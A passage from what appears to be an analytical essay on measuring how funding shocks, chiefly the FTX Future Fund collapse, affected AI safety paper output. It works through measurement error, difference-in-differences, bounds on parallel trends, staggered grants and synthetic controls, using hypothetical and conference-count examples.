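The number of conference papers also depends on who receives the funding. The Future Fund supported individuals and nonprofits as well as universities, while the National Science Foundation mainly funds academics, who need conference papers for their careers. A shift from the first kind of funder to the second could have raised the conference count even if the money bought less research.

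Funding can also lower coverage. A nonprofit with secure long-term support may stop submitting to conferences, and a researcher who leaves a university for a company may publish less. An Alignment Project grant for a proof in complexity theory might lead to a paper at a theory conference that the dataset doesn't include. The direction of the error is therefore unclear, although funders that favour academics with a record of publication will usually raise the count.

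In statistical terms, the measurement error is correlated with the treatment. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this error. The table repeats the example with larger fields, assuming papers arrive independently.

| Counted papers, before and after | Estimated rise | 95% interval | True rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 and 60 | 50% | 1% to 124% | 0% |
| 400 and 600 | 50% | 32% to 70% | 0% |
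| 4,000 and 6,000 | 50% | 44% to 56% | 0% |

A careful analyst with 100 papers in total would at least admit that the effect might be tiny, but with 10,000 would be confident in a wrong conclusion.

### Twice the staff, fifteen times the papers

The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose 15.5-fold, from 48 to 744, while the estimated number of full-time technical AI safety staff only doubled, from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025. These figures imply that output per person rose about eightfold, from 0.16 papers a year to 1.24. Language models may have made researchers faster, but the evidence on chatbots and productivity doesn't show gains close to that size.

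Much of the gap exists because the two figures cover different people. The staff estimate is the sum of rough headcounts for about 70 organisations and research groups. It leaves out people who work on safety in ordinary university departments, and many Chinese groups. The paper count includes anyone who gets a safety paper accepted, even if they never write another. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a visible connection to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the dataset's makers could retrieve (16%) had one. They estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the drop in share.

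Limiting the count to connected papers narrows the gap. The 2022 and 2025 shares aren't available, but if they were a half and a fifth, connected papers would have risen about sixfold, from 24 to 149, and output per staff member would have tripled. Several things could explain the rest. Staff may have moved from forum posts to conferences, which would change what the count covers. They may also have worked more with outsiders, which would raise the count because a paper with one safety researcher and seven other authors counts as a whole paper. Better tools probably helped, and some people who joined in 2021 and 2022 would have published little in their first year.

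Headcount and paper counts suit different purposes. Headcount is more relevant if a grant aims to bring people into the field, and it responds within months because it doesn't depend on conference schedules. But it is at least as easy to inflate as the paper count. A company can rename a team that filters abusive content as a safety team, and the list of organisations can grow because somebody searched harder. The paper count is better at picking up outsiders who change direction, which several funding programmes said they hoped to encourage. When the two measures disagree by this much, an estimate of how funding affects "the field" needs to define the field first.

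### Citations, ratings, replication and adoption

All these counts treat a trivial paper and an important one alike. The maker of the Claude database thinks most of the papers in it are not substantive. Measures of quality have their own problems, and most take longer.

Citations show whether other researchers used a paper, or at least felt they should mention it. They take a couple of years to build up, so a fair comparison needs a fixed window, such as the first two years after publication. ETO's averages have no such window. Its US articles from 2019–2024 average 48.1 citations and its Chinese articles 35.5. But Chinese output grew much faster, so a larger share of it is recent and has had less time to collect citations.

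Even a fixed window doesn't make papers from different years comparable, because the number of papers that could cite them has grown. The three conferences published 149 safety papers in the two years after 2021 and 1,114 in the two years after 2023. If each new paper cites the same number of recent ones, this growth alone would raise citations per paper whenever the field speeds up. Dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same age and topic helps, but it hides any improvement in the field as a whole. Citation counts are also easy to game, since authors can cite themselves and their friends, and language models that draft reference lists make this easier.

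Blind expert rating comes closer to what funders want to know. Raters read a mix of papers from both periods, with names and funders removed, and judge how much each one contributes. The main obstacle is finding raters. *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* began as part of a plan to compare companies by quality-adjusted output, but its author gave up on the ratings, largely because scorers would be hard to find. If three raters each spent two hours on every paper, rating 100 papers from each period would take 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks, from people who could be doing alignment research.

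Blinding raters is also difficult in this field. Removing model names won't hide that a paper testing GPT-3 is from a different period than one testing GPT-5. Raters will know how the older ideas turned out, and in a small field they will recognise some of the work. They also can't rely on good prose to identify good research, because Kusumegi and colleagues found that it no longer signals quality in papers written with AI help.

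AI raters would be cheaper, but so far even the people who use them don't trust them much. The maker of the Claude database had Claude score papers for novelty and applicability, but advises against relying on the scores. The conference dataset's makers wanted to score each paper's relevance to extreme risks, but decided against it because language models judged this poorly. They also noticed that human judgements sometimes contradicted each other. Human ratings are harder to game than citations, but an AI rater might be easier to game because authors could test drafts on it until the score went up.

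Replication is a narrower test of whether a result holds when someone else repeats the work. It is hard to fake if the replicators are independent. But it can cost almost as much as new research, it may take years, and people tend to replicate famous results, so the sample is unrepresentative. In alignment research, a company may also have withdrawn the model used in the original experiment. A funder that rewarded replication would also encourage safe, small claims. A grantee whose results all replicate might be careful, or might only be testing things that everyone already believed.

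Later adoption by AI developers is probably the best evidence that a technique was useful, but it also takes the longest to appear. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper on training AI systems with human judgements about which behaviour was better. ChatGPT, whose training used a version of this method, came out five years later. An evaluation in 2019 would have counted the work as one paper.

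Adoption as a measure favours methods that help sell products. Training with human feedback made chatbots pleasant to use as well as less harmful, but companies might be reluctant to adopt a method that only prevented a rare disaster. Outsiders often can't see which methods companies use, and companies have a reason to publicise the ones that reflect well on them. Adoption is also a poor measure of foundational theory, which might matter only through later work that builds on it.

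### Why count papers anyway

Counts take little effort to produce, and anyone can check them. The conference dataset comes with public code, the instructions given to the classifier, and the classifier's reasoning for every safety paper. A critic who thinks the safety class is too wide can change the definition and run the classifier again. The judgments of an expert panel that met once can't be rerun this way, and the panel probably wouldn't have covered papers as far back as 2019.

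Counting preprints before peer review may also be less of a problem than it seems. 72news.ru describes a comparison of about 73,000 biomedical preprints with their peer-reviewed versions, in which the main conclusions changed substantially in only 10% of cases. The study used AI to compare abstracts and covered only preprints that journals later accepted, though rejected ones would be the bigger worry.

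Analysts can also measure coverage instead of assuming it is constant. They could ask 30 research groups to list everything they produced in 2022 and 2025, including forum posts and internal reports that later became public, and check what share the dataset contains. If the shares were 40% and 60%, as in the example above, the corrected totals would be 48/0.4 = 120 and 744/0.6 = 1,240, and growth would be about tenfold instead of 15.5-fold. However, the groups that keep good records may not be typical, and their lists would still include relabelled work. To check for relabelling, analysts would have to read the methods sections of a sample of papers from both years, without the abstracts, and decide whether the research itself had changed.

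## Can a comparison group remove the confounds?

Correcting separately for conference growth, new models and changes in coverage requires information that mostly doesn't exist. If some researchers went through the same years without the funding shock, an analyst can instead use them as a comparison group, treating the change in their output as the combined effect of everything else and subtracting it from the change in the affected researchers' output.

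Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The estimate is the change in the funded group minus the change in an unfunded group over the same period:

estimated effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

T is the funded group's output, C is the unfunded group's, and the subscripts mark the periods before and after the shock. The method relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed equally without the shock. With (0) again standing for the world without a grant, this means

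T₂(0) − T₁(0) = C₂(0) − C₁(0)

No dataset can confirm this, because T₂(0) never happens.

In the toy example from the start, the field went from 100 papers to 160 with the grant and would have gone from 95 to 150 without it. A comparison group whose output rose by 55 satisfies parallel trends exactly. The estimate is then 60 − 55 = 5, half the true effect of 10, because anticipation had already added 5 papers to the baseline. If the comparison group's output rose by only 40, the estimate would be 20.

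Roth and colleagues give a simple model in which parallel trends holds:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + εᵢₜ

Here αᵢ is researcher i's usual output, φₜ is the effect of year t on everyone's output, and εᵢₜ is everything else. The two groups can have different values of α, so a funder can pick more productive researchers without biasing the estimate. Picking researchers whose output was about to rise anyway does bias it, because that rise is part of ε. φ covers bigger conferences, classifier drift and chatbots that speed up writing, but only to the extent that they affect both groups equally.

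### Three comparison groups for the FTX collapse

In a study of the Future Fund's collapse, the treated group is the AI safety grantees who lost their funding. The most direct comparison would be with people who had grants from other funders, such as Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. Both groups do similar work, submit to the same conferences and got access to ChatGPT on the same day.

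Trends among the grantees and the comparison group could still differ. The Future Fund operated for only nine months and supported many individuals, so its grantees may have been newer to the field. Newcomers tend to publish more each year whoever funds them, and someone with no project under way can switch to studying chatbots more easily than a group halfway through a three-year plan. Public attention could also have reduced output at nonprofits that do advocacy as well as research, if they spent 2023 answering journalists and officials instead of writing papers.

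Roth and colleagues warn that matching people on their 2022 output to make the groups more alike can make the bias worse. Suppose Future Fund grantees normally publish 4 papers a year and other grantees 6. Matching on 4 papers selects other grantees who had an unusually bad 2022. They return to 6 the next year, so the collapse appears to have reduced each Future Fund grantee's output by 2 papers even if it had no effect.

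Spillovers are a bigger problem, because the groups share a funder. Open Philanthropy gave emergency grants to people in the treated group and expected to raise its funding standard for everyone. Suppose each group would normally publish 100 papers a year. The collapse reduces the output of the Future Fund's grantees by 20 papers, and emergency grants restore 12 of those. If the emergency money comes out of a fixed budget, the other grantees might publish 12 fewer papers.

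| | Without the collapse | With the collapse | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future Fund grantees | 100 | 92 | −8 |
| Other funders' grantees | 100 | 88 | −12 |

Difference-in-differences gives −8 − (−12) = +4. The collapse seems to have helped its victims, while the field has lost 20 papers.

Staff and co-authors also connect the groups. If an engineer leaves a collapsed project for an Open Philanthropy grantee and takes along two papers' worth of work, the estimate is −4 papers, although the field has lost nothing. A paper with authors from both groups counts toward both, so if the collapse prevents it, the loss cancels out of the estimate.

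An analyst could avoid some of this by comparing safety with the conference dataset's fairness class or its reliability and explainability class. Researchers in these classes use similar methods, and few of them depended on the Future Fund. But new models probably affected the three classes very differently. Red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave, accounts for 286 safety papers, and these researchers had far more to work on once chatbots were public. Reliability researchers also gained a new subject, since chatbots state falsehoods so fluently. Fairness researchers had long studied automated decisions in areas such as lending, and much of that work didn't need a chatbot. Public warnings about advanced AI probably also drew more newcomers to safety than to fairness.

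Relabelling causes a larger error in this design than in a simple count. When ten papers that authors would once have called explainability research move into the safety class, the safety count rises by 10 and the comparison count falls by 10, so the estimate rises by 20. The treatment is also diluted. If 5 of the 48 safety papers in 2022 depended on the Future Fund, losing all 5 would reduce the safety count by only about 10%.

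Two flawed comparison groups can be more useful than one. Roth and colleagues describe a method called bracketing, which assumes that the treated group's trend without the shock would have fallen between the trends of two other groups. If fairness papers had grown by 50% from 2022 to 2023 and reliability papers had tripled, safety papers would have numbered between 72 and 144 without the collapse. The actual count was 101, so the effect would lie between −43 and +29 papers. This range is valid if growth in safety papers would have fallen between growth in the other two fields. If chatbots and public attention increased safety papers more than either fairness or reliability papers, the range would not contain the true effect.

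The broadest comparison uses all other machine-learning papers at the three conferences. Spillovers are smaller, because the Future Fund's collapse could hardly affect thousands of papers on computer vision or robotics. But these papers have less in common with alignment papers, and the result depends completely on how the analyst measures change.

| | 2022 | 2024 | Increase | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
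| Safety papers | 48 | 370 | 322 | 7.7-fold |
| All other papers | 4,950 | 8,535 | 3,585 | 1.7-fold |

The comparison gives estimates in opposite directions depending on whether it uses counts or growth rates, and both are absurd. In counts, the estimate is 322 − 3,585 = −3,263, which would mean the collapse reduced the number of safety papers by 68 times the number published in 2022. In growth rates, the estimate is 7.7/1.7, which would mean the collapse multiplied safety papers by about 4.5.

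### Counts or logarithms

The sign can change even when the groups differ less in size than this. For example, a funded group might go from 100 papers to 150 while an unfunded group goes from 20 to 36.

| | Funded group without the grant | Funded group with the grant | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel in counts | 100 + 16 = 116 | 150 | +34 papers |
| Parallel in logarithms | 100 × 1.8 = 180 | 150 | −30 papers |

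The logarithmic estimate is log(1.5) − log(1.8) = −0.18, a loss of 17%. The arithmetic is correct in both rows, but the assumptions differ. The unfunded group gained 16 papers, an increase of 80%. The logarithmic estimate assumes that any group would have grown by 80%, while the other estimate assumes that any group would have gained 16 papers.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that there are essentially three cases in which parallel trends holds on every scale that preserves the order of outcomes. In the first, grants are as good as random. In the second, the distribution of output within each group would stay the same over time without grants. In the third, some researchers receive grants as if by lottery, and the distribution of output among the rest would stay the same without grants. Alignment funders choose grantees carefully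 and the field is growing quickly, so none of the three seems likely.

Roth and Sant'Anna also offer a test of whether the choice of scale matters. If it doesn't, the share of researchers at each level of output must change by the same number of percentage points in both groups. Suppose the share of unfunded researchers who published nothing fell from 50% in the first year to 30% in the second. If only 10% of the funded researchers published nothing in the first year, the same fall would take their share to −10%, which is impossible, so parallel trends can't hold on every scale. Roth and Sant'Anna found such a violation in US wage data for 2007–2015, where the method implied a negative number of workers earning about $5 to $7 an hour. Data for 2010–2015 passed the test, though they caution that passing doesn't prove the choice of scale doesn't matter.

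Choosing between counts and logarithms therefore requires knowing how the confounder changes output. Conference growth and tools that make everyone 10% faster both multiply the number of papers in most topics, so they favour logarithms. Counts would be better if a conference set aside 20 places for each topic, because that would add the same number of papers to each. When both kinds of change happen together, neither scale is exactly right.

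Logarithms are hard to use with data on individual researchers, because many people publish nothing in a given year and zero has no logarithm. *Concerns in DID*, a chapter of an online data-analysis guide, describes the econometrician Jeffrey Wooldridge's proposal to use a Poisson model instead. The model assumes that the average output of both groups would have changed by the same ratio, so individual researchers can have zero output. In the example above, it would give 1.5/1.8 − 1 = −17%, the same as the logarithms.

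For alignment research, ratios seem the better default because most of the known confounders multiply output. An analyst should still report both ratios and differences. If the two disagree on the direction of the effect, the analyst can't tell from the data whether the funding helped.

### Did support hold researchers back?

The conference dataset makes it dangerously easy to compare safety papers that have a visible tie to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder with safety papers that don't.

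| | 2019 | 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tied to a tracked organisation or funder | 5 | 150 | 30-fold |
| No visible tie | 4 | 804 | 201-fold |

If support had no effect and the trends were parallel in logarithms, the 5 tied papers should have grown to 5 × 201 = 1,005, but they grew to only 150. On a causal reading, support reduced output by 85%. The estimated effect is also negative in counts, with an increase of 145 for tied papers and 800 for the others, so the choice of scale isn't the main problem this time.

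In the table, tied papers had support in both 2019 and 2026, and the others had none in either year. Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of a change in treatment, but neither group's funding changed.

The groups also contain different people in each year, so the first 5 papers and the later 150 come from different sets of people. A researcher who published without support in 2019 and won a grant in 2022 moves from one row to the other, as does a fellow who finishes a training programme and takes a university job.

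A tie doesn't always mean a grant, either. Google DeepMind authors appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI authors on 74 and Anthropic authors on 51, and most of them are company employees. Authors thank Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also makes grants, in 8. An effect of "support" in this table would be some average of the effects of a salary at a large company, a summer fellowship and a research grant.

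The least obvious error comes from using the papers to identify who had support. A grantee whose work never appears at one of the three conferences is missing from the data, so the table can't show grants that failed. A grantee who forgets to thank the funder counts as unsupported, as does anyone whose funder isn't on the list, and new funders are the most likely to be missing. Correcting the 2026 figures for the estimated 10% of missed affiliations would give about 167 tied papers and 787 others, or 33-fold growth against 197-fold, which barely changes the result. The correction would not add the grantees who published nothing. Renault and colleagues found a related problem when output determined the date of treatment, whereas here it determines who counts as treated.

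The starting numbers are also tiny. Moving one of the four 2019 papers without a tie into the group with ties would make the growth rates 25-fold and 268-fold.

Spillovers might even reverse the conclusion. Supported researchers released tools, defined problems and trained students, and outsiders could benefit from this work without a formal tie. Suppose that support had led to half of the 804 papers without ties. Those 402 papers would then count against the support that produced them. If a programme aims to attract newcomers, as OpenAI's Superalignment grants did, succeeding at that makes it look worse in this comparison.

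Chatbots probably affected the groups unequally too. Researchers at safety organisations were already working on safety in 2022, but tens of thousands of other machine-learning researchers could switch to it. If a small share of them did, that would be enough to produce most of the 201-fold growth.

A usable comparison would use a fixed list of people from funders' pre-shock records and a second list of similar people without grants. It would count everything the people on each list published afterwards, whether or not the papers acknowledged anyone.

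### One collapse is one observation

Even with good lists, the analyst has to judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. Standard formulas assume many independent treated groups and can be badly wrong when that assumption fails.

Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2002) measured the problem in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* They took 21 years of data on American women's wages and assigned fictitious laws to 25 randomly chosen states. A test at the 5% level should find an effect of such a law 5% of the time, but it found one in up to 45% of the trials.

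The cause was that errors persist. A state with unusually high wages one year tends to have high wages the next, so twenty years of data contain much less information than twenty independent observations. In a long series where each error depends on the one before it,

estimated variance / true variance = (1 − ρλ) / (1 + ρλ)

where ρ is the correlation between one year's error and the next, and λ is the same correlation for the treatment, which is high because a law or a grant usually stays in place. With ρ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, the ratio is 0.38. The reported standard error is then about 60% of the true one, and a 5% test finds an effect where there is none about 23% of the time. Good and bad years in research output probably persist too.

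One remedy is to average all the years before the shock into one number and all the years after it into another. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan reported in their working paper that this did poorly with few groups, but in the journal version (2004) they reported that it works well even for small numbers of states if the test accounts for the true sample size. Averaging is easy to apply to alignment data, but it doesn't create more treated groups.

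Conley and Taber, in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, cover the case where only one group is treated. The estimate then equals the true effect plus that group's own noise. Adding comparison groups improves the estimate of the shared trend but doesn't reduce the treated group's noise. With many comparison groups, though, the analyst can estimate how large such noise usually is, by calculating how far each untreated group strayed from the shared trend, and then check whether the treated group strayed unusually far. In their example, on merit scholarships for college students, the estimate is about 0.08 and the 90% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.19, much wider than the standard method's interval.

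The conference dataset has four classes, which leaves three comparison groups for safety. Safety would change the most of the four by luck one time in four, so the p-value can't fall below 0.25. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 comparison groups. An analyst could get them by dividing machine learning into finer topics, but the method assumes that noise is similar across groups. Chance alone typically moves a count of 48 papers by about 14% and a count of 1,000 by about 3%, so comparing safety with larger topics would make its change look exceptional only because safety has fewer papers. Roth and colleagues describe an extension that adjusts for differences in size.

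With that adjustment, the method can establish only that safety papers changed more than topics usually do. This isn't enough to attribute the change to FTX's collapse, because ChatGPT would have made safety an outlier in 2023 and 2024 even if FTX had survived.

Comparing individual grantees may not solve the shortage of treated groups, even though the Future Fund had many grantees. Roth and colleagues recommend clustering standard errors at the level at which treatment is independently assigned. A single bankruptcy hit every Future Fund grantee on the same day, so on a strict reading they form one treated cluster. Anything else that affected them together, such as the fund's preference for newcomers, does not average out of the estimate. As an alternative, Roth and colleagues suggest treating such shared shocks as violations of parallel trends and asking how large they could be.

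### How different could the trends have been?

Most analysts start by checking whether the two groups followed similar trends before the shock. This check is sensible but weak, because groups with similar trends beforehand can still diverge later for reasons unrelated to the shock. Roth and colleagues borrow an example in which boys and girls grow at similar rates until about 13 and then diverge. A study of how bar mitzvahs, which boys have at 13, affect height would find parallel trends beforehand and a large apparent effect afterwards.

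*Pretest with Caution* (Roth, 2022) also shows that these tests often miss real differences in trends. For example, the gap between two groups might widen steadily while the grant does nothing. With one comparison before the grant and one after, both equally noisy, a gap that the test detects half the time beforehand will also produce a false effect half the time afterwards. Publishing only the studies that pass can make the problem worse, because a study with a real difference in trends passes when chance hides it.

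The table shows an example of this from the safety data, comparing growth in safety papers with growth in all other papers at the three conferences.

| Years | Safety papers | Other papers | Relative growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019–20 | ×2.89 | ×1.35 | ×2.13 |
| 2020–21 | ×1.19 | ×1.27 | ×0.94 |
| 2021–22 | ×1.55 | ×1.07 | ×1.45 |
| 2022–23 | ×2.10 | ×1.32 | ×1.60 |

From 2021 to 2022, the number of safety papers grew 45% more than the number of other papers. There are so few papers that the 95% interval is −8% to +128%, assuming papers arrive independently, so an analyst who tested only that year would find no significant difference in trends. The next year's figure, 60%, is statistically significant, and the analyst would conclude that the collapse of FTX had increased output, even though the difference in growth had been nearly as large the year before.

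Including 2019 would have exposed the problem, because the growth from 9 papers to 48 is too large to attribute to chance. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, argues generally for using more data from before a treatment, because more data improves the test's power and gives any divergence between the groups more time to appear.

*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (Safari and Babaei, 2026) compared 13,847 articles by whether the first author worked in an English-speaking country. After 2022, the novelty of abstracts from other countries fell by 0.18 standard deviations relative to the English-speaking group. Although the two groups' trends in 2020–22 were almost identical, Safari and Babaei decline to call the result an effect of language models, because everyone had access to ChatGPT and two earlier years of data can't establish parallel trends. They also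 note that articles published in 2023 may have been written before ChatGPT's release. When they moved the dividing line to 2024, the estimated decline shrank to 0.14 standard deviations.

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the yes-or-no test with a limit. The analyst assumes the difference in trends after the shock was at most M times the largest difference before it, and reports every effect consistent with that assumption. Setting M = 1 assumes the later difference was no larger than the largest earlier one.

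In the table, the largest earlier difference was a factor of 2.13, in 2019–20. If safety had grown at the same rate as other topics, there would have been 63 safety papers in 2023. Allowing for a factor of 2.13 in either direction gives a range of 30 to 135. The actual count was 101, so the effect of the collapse lies between −34 and +71 papers. The full method would widen this range to allow for chance. The claim that the collapse raised output holds only for M below about 0.6.

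Dropping 2019, which had only nine papers, reduces the largest earlier difference to 1.45. The range becomes +9 to +57, which would mean that losing a major funder certainly helped. This conclusion wrongly assumes that 2023 was no more unusual for the field than 2021 or 2022, despite the arrival of ChatGPT. Roth and colleagues give a similar example, in which a treatment begins at the start of an exceptionally deep recession and calm earlier years are a poor guide to how far trends might diverge.

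Of the methods so far, these bounds are the most useful for the FTX collapse, because they show which assumption the answer depends on. An analyst can also narrow them with outside knowledge. For example, if losing the money can't have increased the number of papers, the first range shrinks to a loss of 0 to 34 papers. The upper limit of 34 still depends on a jump from 9 papers to 26 in 2020, which had nothing to do with chatbots.

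### Grants that arrive at different times

Programmes that make grants every year allow a better comparison than one funder's collapse does. If some groups receive money in 2023 and others in 2025, the later groups can serve as a comparison for the earlier ones. They are a more natural comparison than groups that never get funding, because the same funder eventually chose them.

The usual regression for such data gives each group its own level and each year an effect shared by all groups, then estimates a single effect of funding. Roth and colleagues, drawing on work by Andrew Goodman-Bacon, explain that this regression also uses already funded groups as a comparison for groups funded later. This biases the estimate when a grant's effect builds up over time, as it will here because of publication lag.

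Suppose two groups would each publish 50 papers a year without a grant. A grant adds 4 visible papers in its first year and 14 in its second, as in the earlier example of lags.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group funded from year 1 | 50 | 54 | 64 |
| Group funded from year 2 | 50 | 50 | 54 |

From year 0 to year 1, the funded group gains 4 papers and the other gains none, so the estimate is +4, which is correct. From year 1 to year 2, the newly funded group gains 4 papers while the group funded earlier gains 10. Using the earlier group as the comparison gives an estimate of 4 − 10 = −6. The regression averages the two estimates and gives an effect of −1, although every grant increased output in every year.

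Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's method avoids this by comparing funded groups only with groups that have no grant yet. For the groups first funded in year g, the effect in a later year t is

ATT(g, t) = their change since year g − 1, minus the same change among groups still unfunded in year t

In the table, this gives the correct 4 for year 1. It gives no estimate for year 2 because no unfunded group remains by then. Adding a third group that stays at 50 papers would give the correct figures for both groups, 14 for the first and 4 for the second.

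Comparing funded groups with groups still waiting for a grant is probably the most promising form of difference-in-differences for alignment research, but it can't help with shocks that reach every grantee on the same day, such as FTX's collapse or the Alignment Project's awards. It suits funders such as Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund, which have made grants over many years and keep records of the award dates. If the waiting groups are holding work back in the hope of getting a grant, their low output would make the funded groups look better by comparison.

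The samples are also small. The 120 conference papers that thank Open Philanthropy span eight years, or about 15 a year, and chance alone can move a count of 15 by about 50% in either direction. Including preprints and forum posts would help, as would combining several years of grants, but combining years assumes that grants made in 2020 and 2025 have similar effects despite all the changes in models between them. And as Coefficient Giving expands, fewer groups without a grant remain for comparison.

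## Can a synthetic control stand in for the missing counterfactual?

It is hard to find one group of papers or researchers that was developing just as AI safety was before the FTX Future Fund collapsed. A synthetic control instead uses a weighted average of several unaffected groups, which economists call the donor pool. The analyst picks the weights that make the average follow the affected group as closely as possible before the shock, and the average's path after the shock is the estimate of the counterfactual. Economists designed the method for events that hit one large unit, such as a state or a country, so a shock to one research field looks like a natural use for it.

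### Cigarette sales in California

The best-known example is Proposition 99, which California's voters passed in November 1988. It raised the state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, estimated its effect on cigarette sales from 19 years of earlier data (1970–88) and a donor pool of 38 states. They left out eleven states that had started large tobacco programmes or raised cigarette taxes sharply, because those states couldn't show what happens without such a policy.

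If Y₁ₜ is California's sales per person in year t and Yⱼₜ is the figure for donor state j, the estimated effect is

gapₜ = Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼ·Yⱼₜ

The weights wⱼ can't be negative and must add up to one, which keeps the synthetic state within the range of the real ones. A computer searches for the weights that make the synthetic state most like California before the law. It compares the two on cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988, and on cigarette prices, income, beer consumption and the share of young people. The search doesn't use sales after 1988.

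All the weight went to Utah (33%), Nevada (23%), Montana (20%), Colorado (16%) and Connecticut (7%). In 1988 Californians bought 90.1 packs each, compared with 91.6 in synthetic California and 114.2 in the average donor state. From 1989 to 2000, California's annual sales averaged almost 20 packs per person less than synthetic California's, a fall of about 25%.

To see whether chance could produce such a gap, Abadie and colleagues ran a placebo test. They pretended that each donor state in turn had passed the law, built a synthetic version of it and measured its gap. Some states were impossible to match. New Hampshire had the highest sales in every year before the law, and no average of other states can equal the highest. A large gap there after 1988 says little, so they divided each state's mean squared gap after the law by its mean squared gap before it. The p-value is the share of units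 whose ratio is at least as large as the treated unit's:

p = (number of units with a ratio at least as large) / (J + 1)

where J is the number of donors. California's ratio was about 130, the largest of the 39, so p = 1/39 = 0.026.

The reason for trusting a good match is a model of what each unit would have done without the treatment:

Yᵢₜ(0) = δₜ + θₜ·Zᵢ + λₜ·μᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here δₜ affects every unit equally, Zᵢ is the unit's observed traits, μᵢ is its unobserved traits, and εᵢₜ is noise. θₜ and λₜ are how much the observed and unobserved traits, respectively, matter in year t. Difference-in-differences requires λₜ to stay constant, while a synthetic control allows it to change from year to year. If the weighted donors follow the treated unit closely for many years, they probably share its unobserved traits, because noise alone is unlikely to produce such a close match for that long.

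### Four years of history

*Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) sets out the conditions under which the method works, and alignment research has trouble meeting most of them. One is that the effect must be large compared with the noise. Before the law, the mean squared gap between California and its synthetic control was about 3, so the typical miss was √3 ≈ 1.7 packs, and the estimated effect was more than eleven times as large. In the earlier example of publication lag, the collapse removed only about 4 papers from the 2023 count, while chance alone moves a count of 100 papers by about 10.

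A synthetic control also requires a long run of data from before the change. The conference data has only four yearly points before the collapse, so many different combinations of topics could match them. Topics A to D in the table are hypothetical.

| Year | AI safety (observed) | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 4 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| 2020 | 26 | 20 | 32 | 12 | 40 |
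| 2021 | 31 | 40 | 22 | 36 | 26 |
| 2022 | 48 | 50 | 46 | 60 | 36 |
| 2023 | 101 | 60 | 70 | 150 | 90 |

The average of A and B and the average of C and D both match AI safety exactly in all four early years. For 2023, the first average predicts 65 papers and the second predicts 120. The collapse therefore added 36 papers or removed 19, depending on which average is used, and the early data don't favor either estimate. Any blend of the two averages also fits perfectly, so every effect in between is possible.

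More donors make such accidents more likely. Suppose J topics wander randomly around safety's path, each as likely to be above it as below it in any year. A theorem by the mathematician J. G. Wendel gives the chance that some weighted average of them matches safety perfectly for T years:

1 − (1/2^(J−1)) · Σ C(J−1, k), summed over k = 0 to T−1

where C(J−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from J−1. With 19 donors, the chance is 99.6% for four years of data, 41% for ten years and zero for nineteen. An excellent fit to four points is therefore almost worthless as evidence that the donors resemble AI safety.

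As with Conley and Taber's method, the placebo test needs at least 19 donors to reach a p-value of 0.05, because the smallest possible p-value with J donors is 1/(J + 1). With 19 donors, AI safety would have to rank first, since second place would give 0.10. The analyst would also want spare donors, since some topics will fit badly. When Abadie and colleagues kept only the states that they could match almost as well as California, the pool fell from 38 to 19 and the p-value rose to exactly 0.05. An analyst who began with 19 machine-learning topics and discarded six could not get a p-value below 1/14, or about 0.07.

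Small donor pools are common. Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, reviewed 31 applications and proposed a test for small samples. The test leaves out two units at a time instead of one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of units. In simulations, it could detect large effects even when the usual test could not reach the chosen threshold. For California, it gave a p-value of 0.024, close to the original.

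The basic form of Lei and Sudijono's test still treats every unit as equally likely to have received the treatment. They found that California's result stays significant if each state's chance differed from an equal share by a factor of up to about 1.4. The Future Fund supported AI safety because its founders cared about it. No similar fund was nearly as likely to support object detection and then go bankrupt, so the chances surely differed from equal shares by a factor much larger than 1.4.

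### Matching a field that grew fivefold

The donors must also be able to reproduce the treated unit's past. Whether they can depends on how the analyst measures output, because weights that add up to one make sense only if the units are of similar size or the analyst corrects for size. One correction is to divide each topic's count by its 2019 count. By that measure, AI safety rose from 1 to 5.3 by 2022, while accepted papers as a whole rose to 1.9. A weighted average can't grow faster than the fastest-growing topic in it, so the pool needs a topic that grew at least 5.3-fold over the same period.

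Very few established topics can have grown that quickly. Those that did were probably young and growing for their own reasons, such as diffusion models, a method for generating images. Abadie warns against mixing donors that differ greatly from the treated unit and from each other, because their average can match the treated unit's past without matching what it would have done later if untreated. For example, an equal mix of a booming topic and a stagnant one might match AI safety's growth up to 2022, but the boom could end in 2023.

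Matching topics on yearly growth rates removes differences in size, but growth rates are noisier than counts because each one contains the chance variation of two years. Safety papers grew by 189% from 2019 to 2020, but three more papers in 2019 would have reduced that to 117%. Matching on these rates would therefore select topics partly because they resemble chance variation in the AI safety counts.

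Anticipation is less of a problem here because the collapse was a surprise, but the fund's grants may already have affected the last of the four yearly points. Abadie advises moving the start of the treatment back in such cases, to before any effect is possible. This doesn't bias the estimate, because the method allows the effect to differ in every period. But it would leave only three yearly points to match, and the gap would then measure the effect of gaining the fund and then losing it.

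### Donors and ChatGPT

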